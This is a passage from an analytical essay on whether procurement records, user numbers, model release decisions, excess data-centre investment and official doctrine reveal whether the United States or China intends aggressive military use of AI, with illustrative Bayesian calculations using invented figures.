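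The requests to find American ships and submarines seem more revealing, because they show fairly clearly which navy the PLA expects to fight. But China would want to find those vessels whether it feared an American attack or planned to invade Taiwan and keep the US Navy away. Beijing faces the same difficulty in interpreting the NSA's search for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. In both cases the observer learns who the expected enemy is, which matters a great deal for planning, but almost nothing about who would attack first.

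A few requests might distinguish an aggressive state from a benign one. One of the PLA's encryption notices appears to refer to MISTY1, which the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA may want to read old Japanese messages it has already collected. That suggests spying, which benign states also do. Requests for systems to run ports in occupied territory, or to supply a landing force for months, would be more worrying, because a state that only wanted to defend its own territory would have less use for them. Analysts would need to know how much the PLA spends on each task to recognise such a pattern, and the studies of 2023 and 2024 don't provide that breakdown.

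### When nothing turns up

Finding no sign of a programme is strong evidence that none exists only if a real programme would probably have left one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that an army is connecting a language model to its targeting system. In a country where the public hears of 80% of such projects within a year, a year without reports should lower that estimate to 17%. If the public hears of only 20%, the estimate should fall only to 44%. These percentages are invented, but they show why finding nothing is weaker evidence in China than in the United States.

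The United States is the more open of the two. Companies there announce their contracts, officials talk to newspapers, and a developer can sue the defence secretary. But much of this openness is accidental. If Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, outsiders might never have heard about the 25 pages of restrictions or the letter to weapons contractors. The court order that confirmed Claude's part in military operations came more than a year after they began and mentions them only in passing.

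China publishes more about its military purchases than its reputation suggests. Probasco and colleagues call some of the requests "surprisingly transparent and specific", even on space and cyber operations, probably because the PLA wants bids from companies that have never worked with it. But none of their 9,000 requests is for a major weapons system, although China plainly buys such systems. Because these purchases don't appear in the notices, failing to find an AI-guided missile there is no reason to think it less likely that China is buying one.

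Public procurement notices may also be getting harder to find. The requests that Probasco and colleagues studied are no longer online. If fewer public notices name DeepSeek next year, analysts could not tell from the count alone whether the PLA had lost interest in the model or started buying it in secret.

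## Do customers and release decisions show what AI is for?

Most users of general-purpose AI have no military role. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, far more people than serve in all the world's armed forces. Developers also decide whether to release each model to everyone, to a few chosen organisations, or only to their own staff. Outsiders can often see these choices, but they rarely see an army fine-tune its copy of a model.

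### What a billion users prove

User numbers are good evidence that OpenAI wants to make money. CTV News quotes the company as saying more than two million businesses use its models. Earlier in 2026, when it had 900 million weekly users, OpenAI said it had over 50 million subscribers and earned more than 40% of its revenue from business customers. The paying customers are stronger evidence than the weekly total, because free users cost money to serve. A company with that many customers would need very large data centres even if none of them were military.

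But the same data centres could do a lot of military work without anyone noticing. OpenAI said the service that lets other companies' software use its models was handling more than 15 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. One per cent of that traffic would give a million officers and clerks 216,000 tokens each per day, or roughly 160,000 words. Hacking may need an even smaller share, judging by how cheaply GPT-6.2 Astra got through AISI's hardest test network.

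User numbers are also evidence about the company's motive, while the ministry wants to know the state's. OpenAI can want subscribers while the US government wants help with war plans. Nearly any country with a leading AI company will have many civilian users, whatever its government intends, so the likelihood ratio for this evidence is close to one. A company that kept building data centres with hardly any customers would be more suspicious, though investors sometimes fund construction before there is enough demand.

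### What satellites can and cannot show

The data centre in the minister's satellite pictures closely resembles a real one at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, where the Chinese technology company Huawei runs one of China's largest AI sites. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's computing capacity in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI. They compared it with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

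| Question | Answer for Horinger | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **How much power can it use?** | Up to 286 megawatts for computing, in four buildings | The type, size and number of cooling units |
| **Is it running?** | Three of the four buildings are | Water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured "ghosts" where fans moved during a photograph |
| **How many chips does it have?** | About 113,000, equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips | Huawei's estimated sales, and an assumed four months from sale to use |
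| **Whose work runs there?** | Probably "a diverse set of end users" | Nothing visible from outside |

The pictures reveal a lot about the buildings. The buildings in Horinger's northern zone look almost the same as the others but have far fewer cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a timeline of the site, uses parked cars as a clue that one building had opened.

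The chip count is less certain because it depends on sales estimates as well as photographs. Cottier and Bye give a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, with a central estimate of about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, even the top of the range is only about an eighth of that capacity, so there is little doubt that Colossus 2 is larger.

The gap doesn't show which country is more peaceful. Cottier and Bye blame US export controls for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency, and a hostile China would face the same controls as a benign one. The cooling fans would also look the same whether the chips were used for military planning or for schoolwork.

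ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China is using its compute without information about customers. It proposes "Know Your Customer" checks, like those banks make. These could help when Chinese firms rent chips from companies that are subject to US rules, but Huawei is unlikely to hand over its customer list. A list also wouldn't describe the customers' work.

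An analyst in Beijing would have the same trouble with Colossus 2. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including SpaceX, to put their AI on classified networks, according to *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis by a Fudan University research centre in Shanghai. That is a reason to suspect that SpaceX's models do military work, but the work may well happen on servers outside Colossus 2. SpaceX could train a model at Colossus 2 in Tennessee and send a copy to a military site. Even a complete list of Colossus 2's customers might then not reveal the model's military use.

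### Three ways to release a model

A developer's decision about who gets a model looks like a better clue, since it at least involves a choice about who should have the technology. Each of the main options has an innocent explanation and a worrying one:

| Choice | Benign reading | Hostile reading |
|---|---|---|
| **Publish the weights** | The developer is sharing its technology and giving up control of it | The country's army can use the model too, while the developer keeps something better in reserve |
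| **Limit access to chosen organisations** | Defenders get time to repair their software | A circle of allies learns where everyone else's software is weak |
| **Keep the model internal** | The developer thinks that release would be dangerous | The state gains a capability that rivals cannot study |

Publishing a model's weights is fairly strong evidence that nobody intends *that model* as a secret weapon. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. Rivals can download the model, test it and use it themselves.

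Publishing a model openly is much weaker evidence about the state's aims. The PLA has asked for systems built on DeepSeek and Qwen, so publication doesn't rule out military use. A developer may also publish to win customers from better-known competitors. The United States cannot easily stop foreign developers from publishing their models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the administration left open models out of its framework for advanced AI, which relies on developers' voluntary cooperation.

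Anthropic chose the middle option for Claude Mythos Preview, giving a group of technology and cybersecurity firms access in April 2026 through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Nolan (2026), the company feared that the model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. In June, 9to5Mac (2026) reported an expansion to around 200 organisations, with partners in more than 15 countries.

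The choice of partners mostly fits the defensive explanation. Many of the new partners maintain software that other organisations rely on, so they are the ones who can repair it. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people.

But the hostile reading has some basis. 9to5Mac cites a *Financial Times* report that the new partners included NATO, a military alliance, and the NSA has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. A flaw that a partner finds in a popular program is present in every copy, including those in Beijing, until the supplier fixes it.

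Foreign analysts can check part of this. If the suppliers send their repairs to all customers, a Chinese bank that uses the software becomes safer along with an American one. Analysts could count the repairs, but not the flaws that someone found and kept secret.

Anthropic and OpenAI also withhold some models from release. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe these can be released safely. Some employees want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others question whether to train new ones at all.

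The employees' account embarrasses their employers, so it is better evidence of a safety motive than a company statement would be. It would also be a strange cover for a weapons programme, because it draws attention to how powerful the models are. But a model kept internal for safety reasons is still on the company's servers, and a government might later want it for something else. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

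Internal models also weaken the evidence from user numbers. If companies hold back their best models, a billion people are using less capable ones, and their habits reveal little about what the strongest models are for. Outsiders learned what one unreleased version of Claude could do when an Anthropic mathematician used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. But a spy agency that used such a model to break into a foreign network would not publish the result.

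### When the government has a say

When American developers made release decisions alone, those decisions mainly showed what the companies wanted. The US government became much more involved in June 2026, so a release decision may now reveal something about the state.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June, called for a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", which the government would help choose. The NSA director decides which models qualify, using a classified testing process. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

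Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to Fudan University, the controls applied everywhere outside the United States and to every foreigner inside it, and Anthropic shut off access worldwide. The models returned on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it reportedly got permission for a broad launch in July.

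Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that companies could hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.6 supports his point. The framework was still unpublished in October. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare, Conner (2026) notes that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing them with foreign governments.

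American analysts mostly describe the order as defensive. In *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Ferren sees it as an attempt to give defenders a head start on finding and fixing flaws. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for review, but the administration shortened the period for fear of slowing American companies in their competition with China. Nguyen, in the same paper, stresses that only the labs can see what their newest models can do, so the government needs access to judge the risks.

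A foreign government could reasonably be more concerned about the review. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the review would give agencies time to probe models for both offensive and defensive uses. The NSA does both kinds of work, and 30 days is a long time to have a model that can break through a hardened test network in less than a day. The order mentions restrictions on how the government may use the models during this period. They might forbid attacks on foreign networks, but a foreign government cannot check that while the framework is secret.

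The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed three days after the order, directs agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models "without delay", which would probably add to the suspicion. But it also refers to closing the gap between what the public can use and what those staff can use. That wording suggests that, as far as the White House knew, many soldiers and spies had worse AI than ordinary customers. This would be odd if the civilian products were a front for a secret military programme.

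The export controls are harder to interpret. Fudan University cites a Reuters report that officials feared military or intelligence users in China and Russia would obtain the models. A hostile state would keep its best hacking tools from its rivals, and so would a benign state that feared their spies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that the decision apparently followed Amazon's warning about a way around the models' safeguards. Transformer found it hard to tell whether the government was worried about safety or wanted to crush a company it disliked, and a foreign ministry would presumably find it harder.

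The Fudan University analysis is useful evidence of how these developments look from China, although its writers are academics who don't speak for the Chinese government. They conclude that national security policy now influences releases that companies used to time for commercial reasons. They expect that access will depend increasingly on how much Washington trusts the customer, and that other countries will adjust their own policies in response. They do not conclude that the United States is planning a war, but a defence ministry might be less restrained because its job is to prepare for the worst.

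They also note that American agencies wanted different things. The Commerce Department worried about leaks of the models, while the NSA valued what the models could do. Ferren describes an unresolved argument within the administration over whether to race ahead, harness AI for military advantage or reduce its risks. A foreign analyst who assumed that every release decision was part of a single plan could describe a plan that nobody in Washington had.

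The withdrawal also gives foreign governments a new reason to worry about American AI's large civilian user base. Businesses abroad lost access to two models because of a letter from one US department. A country whose hospitals and banks depended on such models might see them as giving the US leverage over it, even if it believed OpenAI and Anthropic only wanted customers.

### Which changes would be most informative

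A sudden change in who can use AI would usually reveal more than the number of users. Suppose several companies in one country cut off many of their paying customers in the same week, without a convincing commercial reason, while satellite pictures showed their data centres running as hard as before. The compute would be going to some other use. A single company might be training a new model, but if several did this together, the government would probably be responsible.

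Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20% of hostile states would divert compute in a given year and 4% of benign ones would, mostly because they feared an attack. The likelihood ratio would be 5, so a ministry that had put the chance of hostility at 20% should raise it to 56% after seeing a diversion. In a crisis, however, many more benign states would fear an attack and divert compute to their own defence, so a diversion would be weaker evidence of hostility when the ministry most needed it.

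Software fixes are a less dramatic sign, but analysts can track them in peacetime. The June order also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate how flaws are found and fixes distributed. If fixes kept arriving for software that Chinese organisations use, that would support the defensive explanation. If the search for flaws continued but the fixes stopped, foreign governments would have reason to suspect that the NSA was keeping the flaws for itself, though it might want them for spying rather than for an attack.

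Washington could publish the framework and promise not to use early access for offensive hacking, but a hostile government could make the same promise. Helping a rival's hospitals and power companies repair their systems would be more convincing, because it would protect targets that a hostile government might want to attack.

For China, the most useful sign might be its companies no longer publishing their models' weights. If one developer stopped, it might only want to charge more for its models. If they all stopped in the same month, the likely cause would be a government order, which might reflect the same fears about hacking that Washington had in June. The ministry would learn more from who still had access to the new models afterwards. A defensive motive would be plausible if Chinese banks and software firms could use them to repair their systems, but much less plausible if only the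 PLA had access.

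## Does AI spending beyond commercial demand reveal a strategic purpose?

Jervis argues that railways are more alarming when they have no commercial value. A ministry could apply the same reasoning to AI. It would estimate how much profit-seeking investors would spend on a rival's data centres and chips, subtract that from the rival's actual spending, and treat the remainder, called excess investment, as strategic.

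Soviet researchers tried a version of this test on the Space Shuttle. They correctly judged that it would save no money, but wrongly concluded that it was a bomber. AI spending is harder to judge because it comes from many companies, funds and local governments with different reasons to build, while the Shuttle had one owner and one budget.

### Calculating the excess

Take a rival whose companies spend $100 billion on AI data centres. Assume that the investors want a return of 10% a year, and that the equipment lasts five years and is then worthless. To such an investor, a dollar a year for five years is worth about $3.79 today, because later dollars count for less:

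1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + 1/1.1³ + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁵ ≈ 3.79

Dividing 100 by 3.79 gives about 26, so the data centres must earn roughly $26 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs.

The satellite pictures cannot show whether the investors expect $15 billion or $35 billion a year from the data centres. At $15 billion, the data centres are worth about $57 billion to them (15 × 3.79), and the other $43 billion of the spending has no commercial explanation. At $35 billion, they would have paid up to $133 billion, so all of the spending has a commercial explanation.

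Each $1 billion in expected annual returns that the ministry overlooks adds $3.8 billion to its estimate of the excess. If the investors expect $20 billion a year and the ministry thinks they expect $15 billion, it will report an excess of $43 billion when the true figure is $24 billion.

The ministry can look up past spending, but to judge whether it exceeded commercial demand, it also needs to know what returns investors expected when they committed the money. Investors may never have written those expectations down. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that developers pay for a model before anyone knows its commercial value. Later losses don't show that the spending was excessive at the time, because a reasonable investment can still lose money.

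These forecasts go out of date quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, which extrapolates recent revenue to a full year, at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by late August. A January forecast that it would double by late August would have been $45 billion too low.

### What American companies spend and earn

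Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on buildings, servers and other lasting assets in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX*, a running tally of this spending (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

On the assumptions of the invented example, $730 billion would need net returns of about $193 billion a year for five years. But Google reports that about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, and the rest on data centres, which last between seven and 40. If all four companies divided their money that way and the buildings lasted 20 years, they would need only about $139 billion a year. Even before demand for AI is estimated, two reasonable assumptions about how long the assets last give required returns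 that differ by more than $50 billion a year.

Not all of the $730 billion is for AI, either. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion the company spent in the third quarter, and much of the rest presumably went to retail and delivery. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) adds that totals for the big American companies leave out private firms and companies abroad.

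The revenue is large too. *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026) reports that businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter, and that Google's cloud sales had risen 103% in a year. OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion in late September, according to *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $81 billion as of October 31, according to a filing with the US financial regulator cited in *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026).

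Adding these numbers together could count the same dollar twice, first as revenue for OpenAI or Anthropic and then as revenue for the cloud companies from which they rent computing. These numbers are also revenue, while the calculation needs what is left after running costs.

According to its filing, Anthropic has promised $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, and expects to incur $451.6 billion of that by the end of 2030. This is roughly $110 billion a year, well above its present revenue, so the company is relying on future growth.

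It is still unclear whether the American companies are overspending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts in October that "we still have demand that exceeds supply". But the four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell 70% in a year to $62 billion. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its results missed expectations, though investors were also worried about its search business.

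Most of this money belongs to shareholders, who are arguing publicly about whether they will get it back. If the spending turns out to be excessive, the most likely reason is that many investors were wrong.

### State money in China

Private companies do much of the spending in China as well. The credit rating agency Moody's put capital spending by China's leading technology companies at about $65 billion in 2025 and expects $140–165 billion a year in 2026 and 2027, according to Caixin Global (2026). Moody's expects the six largest American companies to spend over $785 billion in 2026, roughly six times as much as their Chinese peers.

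The Chinese companies are under similar financial strain. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, found that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu all had negative free cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, for the first time on record. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* notes that Alibaba's capital spending rose 75% in that quarter while its net profit fell 75%. Amazon's accounts look much the same, and an analyst who called the Chinese figures evidence of a hidden military purpose would have to explain that similarity.

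ByteDance, which Everlyn and colleagues call the largest spender, occupies about a fifth of China's data centre capacity. It is not listed on any stock exchange, so a foreign ministry estimating commercial spending in China has to guess how much ByteDance spends.

The state's money is easier to identify, because governments announce their funds. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) describes several. In June 2026, The Business Times reported in *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* that Chinese agencies were drafting a much larger plan to build a network of linked computing hubs. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the plan would run for five years and use 80% domestic technology.

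| Fund or plan | Date | Size | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Big Fund", first round** | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip makers and their suppliers |
| **Second round** | 2019 | 204 billion yuan ($29 billion) | The same |
| **Third round** | 2024 | 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion) | AI chips and the machines that make them |
| **National AI Industry Investment Fund** | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) | Young companies, from computing to driverless cars |
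| **National venture capital guidance fund** | 2025 | 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) | AI, chips, quantum technology, medicines and others |
| **Computing hubs (draft)** | June 2026 | 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years | Data centres |

The draft plan would cost about $59 billion a year, which is less than Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft now spend in a month. Building is cheaper in China, so the money would buy more there, but spending on this scale doesn't suggest that the state is preparing its computing for war regardless of cost. The United States subsidises the industry too. Wang notes that the third round of the Big Fund alone roughly matches the $52.7 billion in America's CHIPS Act.

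The figures in the table can't simply be added up, because announced money is not the same as money spent. State funds also aim to attract private investors, so the same data centre can appear in both the state and private totals. State-owned telephone companies own about a third of China's data centre capacity, and they sell services to ordinary customers.

The state's share also partly reflects a shortage of other money. Wang reports that foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture capital deals by value in 2018 and roughly 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. Beijing's crackdown on its technology companies frightened off domestic investors. By 2024 the state supplied 82% of new money going into venture funds. The state's share can therefore rise because private investors left, even if the government's aims haven't changed.

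*Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, a 2025 position paper, blurs these distinctions. It says that countries are adding computing capacity although "the near-term purpose of scaling up is unclear", and compares this with the nuclear arms race. Its evidence includes a three-year investment plan by Alibaba, a fund run by a Chinese state bank, and European spending on AI "gigafactories". Alibaba's plan is a business expansion, and none of the three is a weapons programme on its face.

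### Half-empty data centres

Reports of idle Chinese data centres seem to be what the ministry is looking for. TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers* repeated MIT Technology Review's finding that up to 80% of new capacity was unused. 赛格大道 (2026), in *全国500座智算中心*, a Chinese commentary on the country's 500 AI computing centres, reports less idle capacity, with average use at about 30% and customers using only 1.4 billion of the 3.8 billion chip-hours on offer in 2025.

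That last figure can't cover the whole country. One chip running all year supplies 8,760 hours, so 3.8 billion chip-hours would take about 430,000 chips, and Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Horinger site alone has 113,000. The statistic probably leaves out much of the computing that large companies keep for themselves, which they are also most likely to use.

"Use" can also be measured in several ways. Huxiu's *中国算力过剩是个伪命题，但比它更危险的事正在发生* (2026) objects to another 80% estimate, which it attributes to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks*, because the figure mixes ordinary data centres with those built for AI. The article lists five measures, including how many racks contain equipment, how heavily the chips are used, and how much of the capacity earns money. In one centre in western China, fewer than half the racks were full and the installed servers were busy less than 30% of the time, so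 less than 15% of the planned capacity was in use. A reporter could accurately have put the centre's usage at under 50%, 30% or 15%, depending on the measure.

Meanwhile, the companies that build the leading models can't get enough computing power. Alibaba's chief executive said almost no cards in its cloud servers were idle. At a conference in November, an executive at Tencent's financial cloud business said demand was growing three times faster than supply (Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026)). Liang explains in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026) that the shortage is in advanced capacity, while older and weaker chips sit unused because of incompatible software and poor coordination. Many of the empty centres are also far from their customers.

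Idle chips aren't doing military work either, and a stock of ageing, mismatched chips that businesses don't want would make a poor wartime reserve. Beijing also seems keen to put the surplus to commercial use. According to Tom's Hardware's *China is developing nation-spanning network to sell surplus data center compute power*, the authorities plan to link underused sites and sell their spare computing. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that an official marketplace already has more than 10,000 business users. A government could take the chips back in a war, but it could also take Alibaba's, so that possibility doesn't show that the surplus was built for military use.

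### Other reasons to overbuild

The simplest explanation for an empty data centre is that its builders were too optimistic about demand. Many builders in China expected state-owned companies and government offices to be their main customers, but Tom's Hardware reports that this demand fell short. Others planned for customers who would train large models from scratch, but most businesses wanted finished models that they could run or adapt. That work requires different equipment in different places.

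Fear of falling behind can justify spending that even its supporters expect to be partly wasted. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said it might be more convenient to spread the cost over 25 years, but called AI "a once in a lifetime opportunity". A commentary published by Caixin Global (2026) in July argues that direct government investment in AI is worthwhile to avoid technological stagnation, even though it may produce inefficient and redundant projects. A government that agreed would knowingly spend more than commercial returns justified, even without a military motive.

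Investors may also be betting on much stronger AI. The $100 billion outlay might, for example, have a 10% chance of leading to a breakthrough that brings in $200 billion a year and a 90% chance of the data centres earning only $8 billion. The average would be about $27 billion, just enough to justify the investment. But nine times out of ten, an analyst looking back would find about $70 billion of spending that the returns didn't cover. The big companies' public explanations are more ordinary. Fitzgerald counts how often they mention "superintelligence" when reporting their results, and in October neither Amazon nor Google mentioned it.

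China's record with electric cars supports a fourth explanation, industrial policy. Wang describes how subsidies helped create about 500 electric car ventures between 2015 and 2019, roughly 400 of which later closed. The survivors had learned to build cars cheaply, and in 2025 BYD sold more battery-electric cars than Tesla. Overbuilding in AI may have similar effects. Competition among Chinese developers has already cut the price of using their models by more than 90%. Low prices hurt investors but help the government, which wants businesses to adopt AI.

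Local officials have their own reasons to build data centres. They change posts every three to five years, and 赛格大道 explains that their superiors judge them on the money invested, the number of racks and the computing capacity built. Companies care about how much of the capacity customers use and what it costs to run. An official can do well on the superiors' measures with a data centre that nobody uses, and opening one also brings a ceremony and news coverage. Beijing encouraged this by setting its own targets for capacity. A plan translated by CSET called for more than 300 exaflops of computing by 2025 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second).

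*Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that towns and counties now compete with major cities for data centres. Some of this competition is for prestige. Huawei's site in Guizhou, a poor and hilly province, has European-style buildings with a clock tower and a multi-arched bridge.

Finally, China is spending to protect itself against American chip controls. *China wants chips, US needs power* (The Star, 2026) reports a research note from the state-backed investment firm CICC that links China's heavy investment in semiconductors to its restricted access to advanced chips. A domestic chip that costs more and does less can still be worth buying if Washington might cut off the alternative. Wang notes that Beijing set up its National AI Industry Investment Fund days after Washington tightened its controls in January 2025. The controls therefore cause some of the spending beyond commercial demand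 that an American analyst might then find suspicious.

A state may also spend beyond commercial demand for more mundane reasons. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) considers data centres as a use for surplus wind and solar power. Chinese officials and engineers also describe computing as a basic public utility (Zhang, 2026, *National computing grid to become 'public utility'*), and few people expect a public utility to earn 10% a year.

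Excess investment has so many innocent causes that it should be common among benign states. If 80% of hostile states overbuilt and 70% of benign ones did (invented numbers again), finding an excess would take a ministry a great deal of accounting and raise its estimate of the probability that a state is hostile only from 20% to 22%.

### Signs of a military purpose

The size of the remainder says little about its cause, so the ministry would do better to watch how the builders behave when the money runs short. Each explanation leads to somewhat different behaviour:

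| Explanation | What outsiders should see |
|---|---|
| **Overoptimism** | Cuts and cancelled projects once the losses are clear |
| **Fear of falling behind** | Spending that rises and falls with rivals' announcements |
| **Bets on far stronger AI** | Money for research and very large training runs, even with few customers |
| **Industrial policy** | Falling prices, many bankruptcies, then exports |
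| **Local incentives and prestige** | Quick construction, much publicity and empty racks |
| **Insurance against chip controls** | Orders for home-made chips even when foreign ones are better |
| **Military purpose** | Busy, well-guarded sites with no paying customers, and funding that survives every round of cuts |

Spending that continues after commercial losses is weaker evidence of a strategic purpose than it seems. Guizhou keeps adding data centres despite high local debt and limited benefits for residents, according to The Straits Times' *China's AI ambitions hum in Guizhou's hills* (2026). The province's cool climate, renewable power and targets from Beijing could help explain this. Wang reports that more than 100 Chinese data centre projects have been scrapped since 2023. Continued spending would be more informative if it were selective, for example if the government let most failing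 centres close but kept rescuing a few near military bases.

A secure site with no paying customers is better evidence if it is busy, since an empty one may just be another failed investment. Heat from the cooling towers would show that somebody was using the chips. If nobody was trying to sell the capacity, that would suggest the user wasn't looking for commercial work. Even then, the ministry would have to rule out a government weather service or a company training its next model.

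How a government allocates scarce chips may reveal more than how much money it spends. 赛格大道 estimates that China's main advanced production line can make about 2.6 million AI chips in 2026, against a demand of at least 4.2 million, so every good chip that goes to a secret site is one that Alibaba or ByteDance can't have. A government that denied chips to its best companies in order to supply users who paid nothing would be holding back companies it plainly wants to succeed. Overoptimism and local vanity don't explain that choice. Outsiders would struggle to trace where the chips went, but they might hear complaints from the companies that went without.

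Even so, a benign state that feared an invasion might reserve chips for its armed forces, just as it would store fuel.

### When profit hides the purpose

The test can also miss a strategic purpose that exists. In the example where investors expect $35 billion a year, the remainder is zero even if the government plans to take over half the chips in a war. The investors would have built the data centres anyway, so the government gets its strategic reserve without paying for it.

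Under this test, even military sales count as commercial demand. The Pentagon's 2025 awards to four AI companies had ceilings of $200 million each, about 0.3% of OpenAI's current yearly revenue, and the company's accounts would treat such an award as a sale. A much larger contract would make the data centres look more commercial, because it would raise expected returns and reduce the amount of spending beyond commercial demand.

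Patell and Guest point out that the US government could buy highly strategic capabilities from American companies, and that government and companies may become more closely tied. They also cite research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing system. Those writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. That goes too far if it means that Google does what Washington wants, but a profitable company can still be strategically relevant.

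An analyst using this test is therefore more likely to infer a strategic purpose in China than in the United States, whatever either country intends. China pays for more of its AI with public money, and its companies find it harder to charge for their products, so China will have more spending that commercial demand doesn't explain. American companies can raise enormous sums from investors, and the US armed forces can then buy what they need from those companies. A Chinese official could fairly object that the test measures how a country finances its industry rather than what it intends.

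Rising revenue would make a strategic purpose harder to detect from spending. A government that wanted AI mainly for war might once have had to pay for the data centres itself, which would have shown up in its budget. If customers keep spending as they did in 2026, such a government could let them pay for most of the computing it needed.

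## Do official rhetoric and military doctrine reveal intent?

The United States and China both publish a great deal about AI, including how they want their armed forces to use it. A ministry that cannot infer a purpose from a rival's spending could consult these documents, but they may not reveal the rival's intent, because a government planning an attack would also publish documents and would word them with foreign readers in mind.

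### Why talk is cheap

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and nobody can check it. In Kydd's game, a hostile state gains by seeming benign. If the ministry believed every government that promised peaceful AI, hostile governments would all make the promise, and the ministry would have to stop believing it.

Suppose that 99% of benign states and 98% of hostile ones say their AI is for peaceful purposes (these numbers are also invented). If a ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is hostile, hearing the rival say this should lower that estimate only to 19.8%. If the rival declined to say it, as 1% of benign states and 2% of hostile ones would, the estimate should rise to 33%. Diplomats therefore have good reason to notice when a state stops using a familiar phrase.

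Aggressive talk can also be unreliable evidence of intent. Politicians sound tough to win votes, generals exaggerate a rival's strength to win funding, and a peaceful state may want to look fierce to deter attack. Boasts about military AI are probably somewhat more common among hostile states, but there is no reason to think the difference is large.

### When words cost something

Official statements are better evidence of intent when lying would hurt the government that makes them. A government that funds a plan it doesn't mean wastes money. An army that taught its officers a false doctrine to fool foreigners would end up with officers who fought the wrong way. Instructions that a government writes for its own officials have to be accurate enough for them to follow.

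In January the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy that meets some of these conditions. It is a memo from Hegseth to senior Pentagon leaders and commanders, and much of it consists of orders with deadlines. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models within 30 days of public release. Officials will review the funding of any exercise that makes no meaningful use of AI. Within 180 days, all contracts for AI services were to allow "any lawful use".

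That last order was serious. Seven weeks later, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its two restrictions. A foreign analyst who had taken the order at face value in January could have foreseen the dispute.

The Pentagon is also changing its careers and organisation, which few governments would do just to make an impression abroad. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth announced the command, which will cover drones and robots, on 30 September. A four-star officer will lead it, and each military department is phasing in new job categories for specialists in autonomous warfare. Each service will also set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

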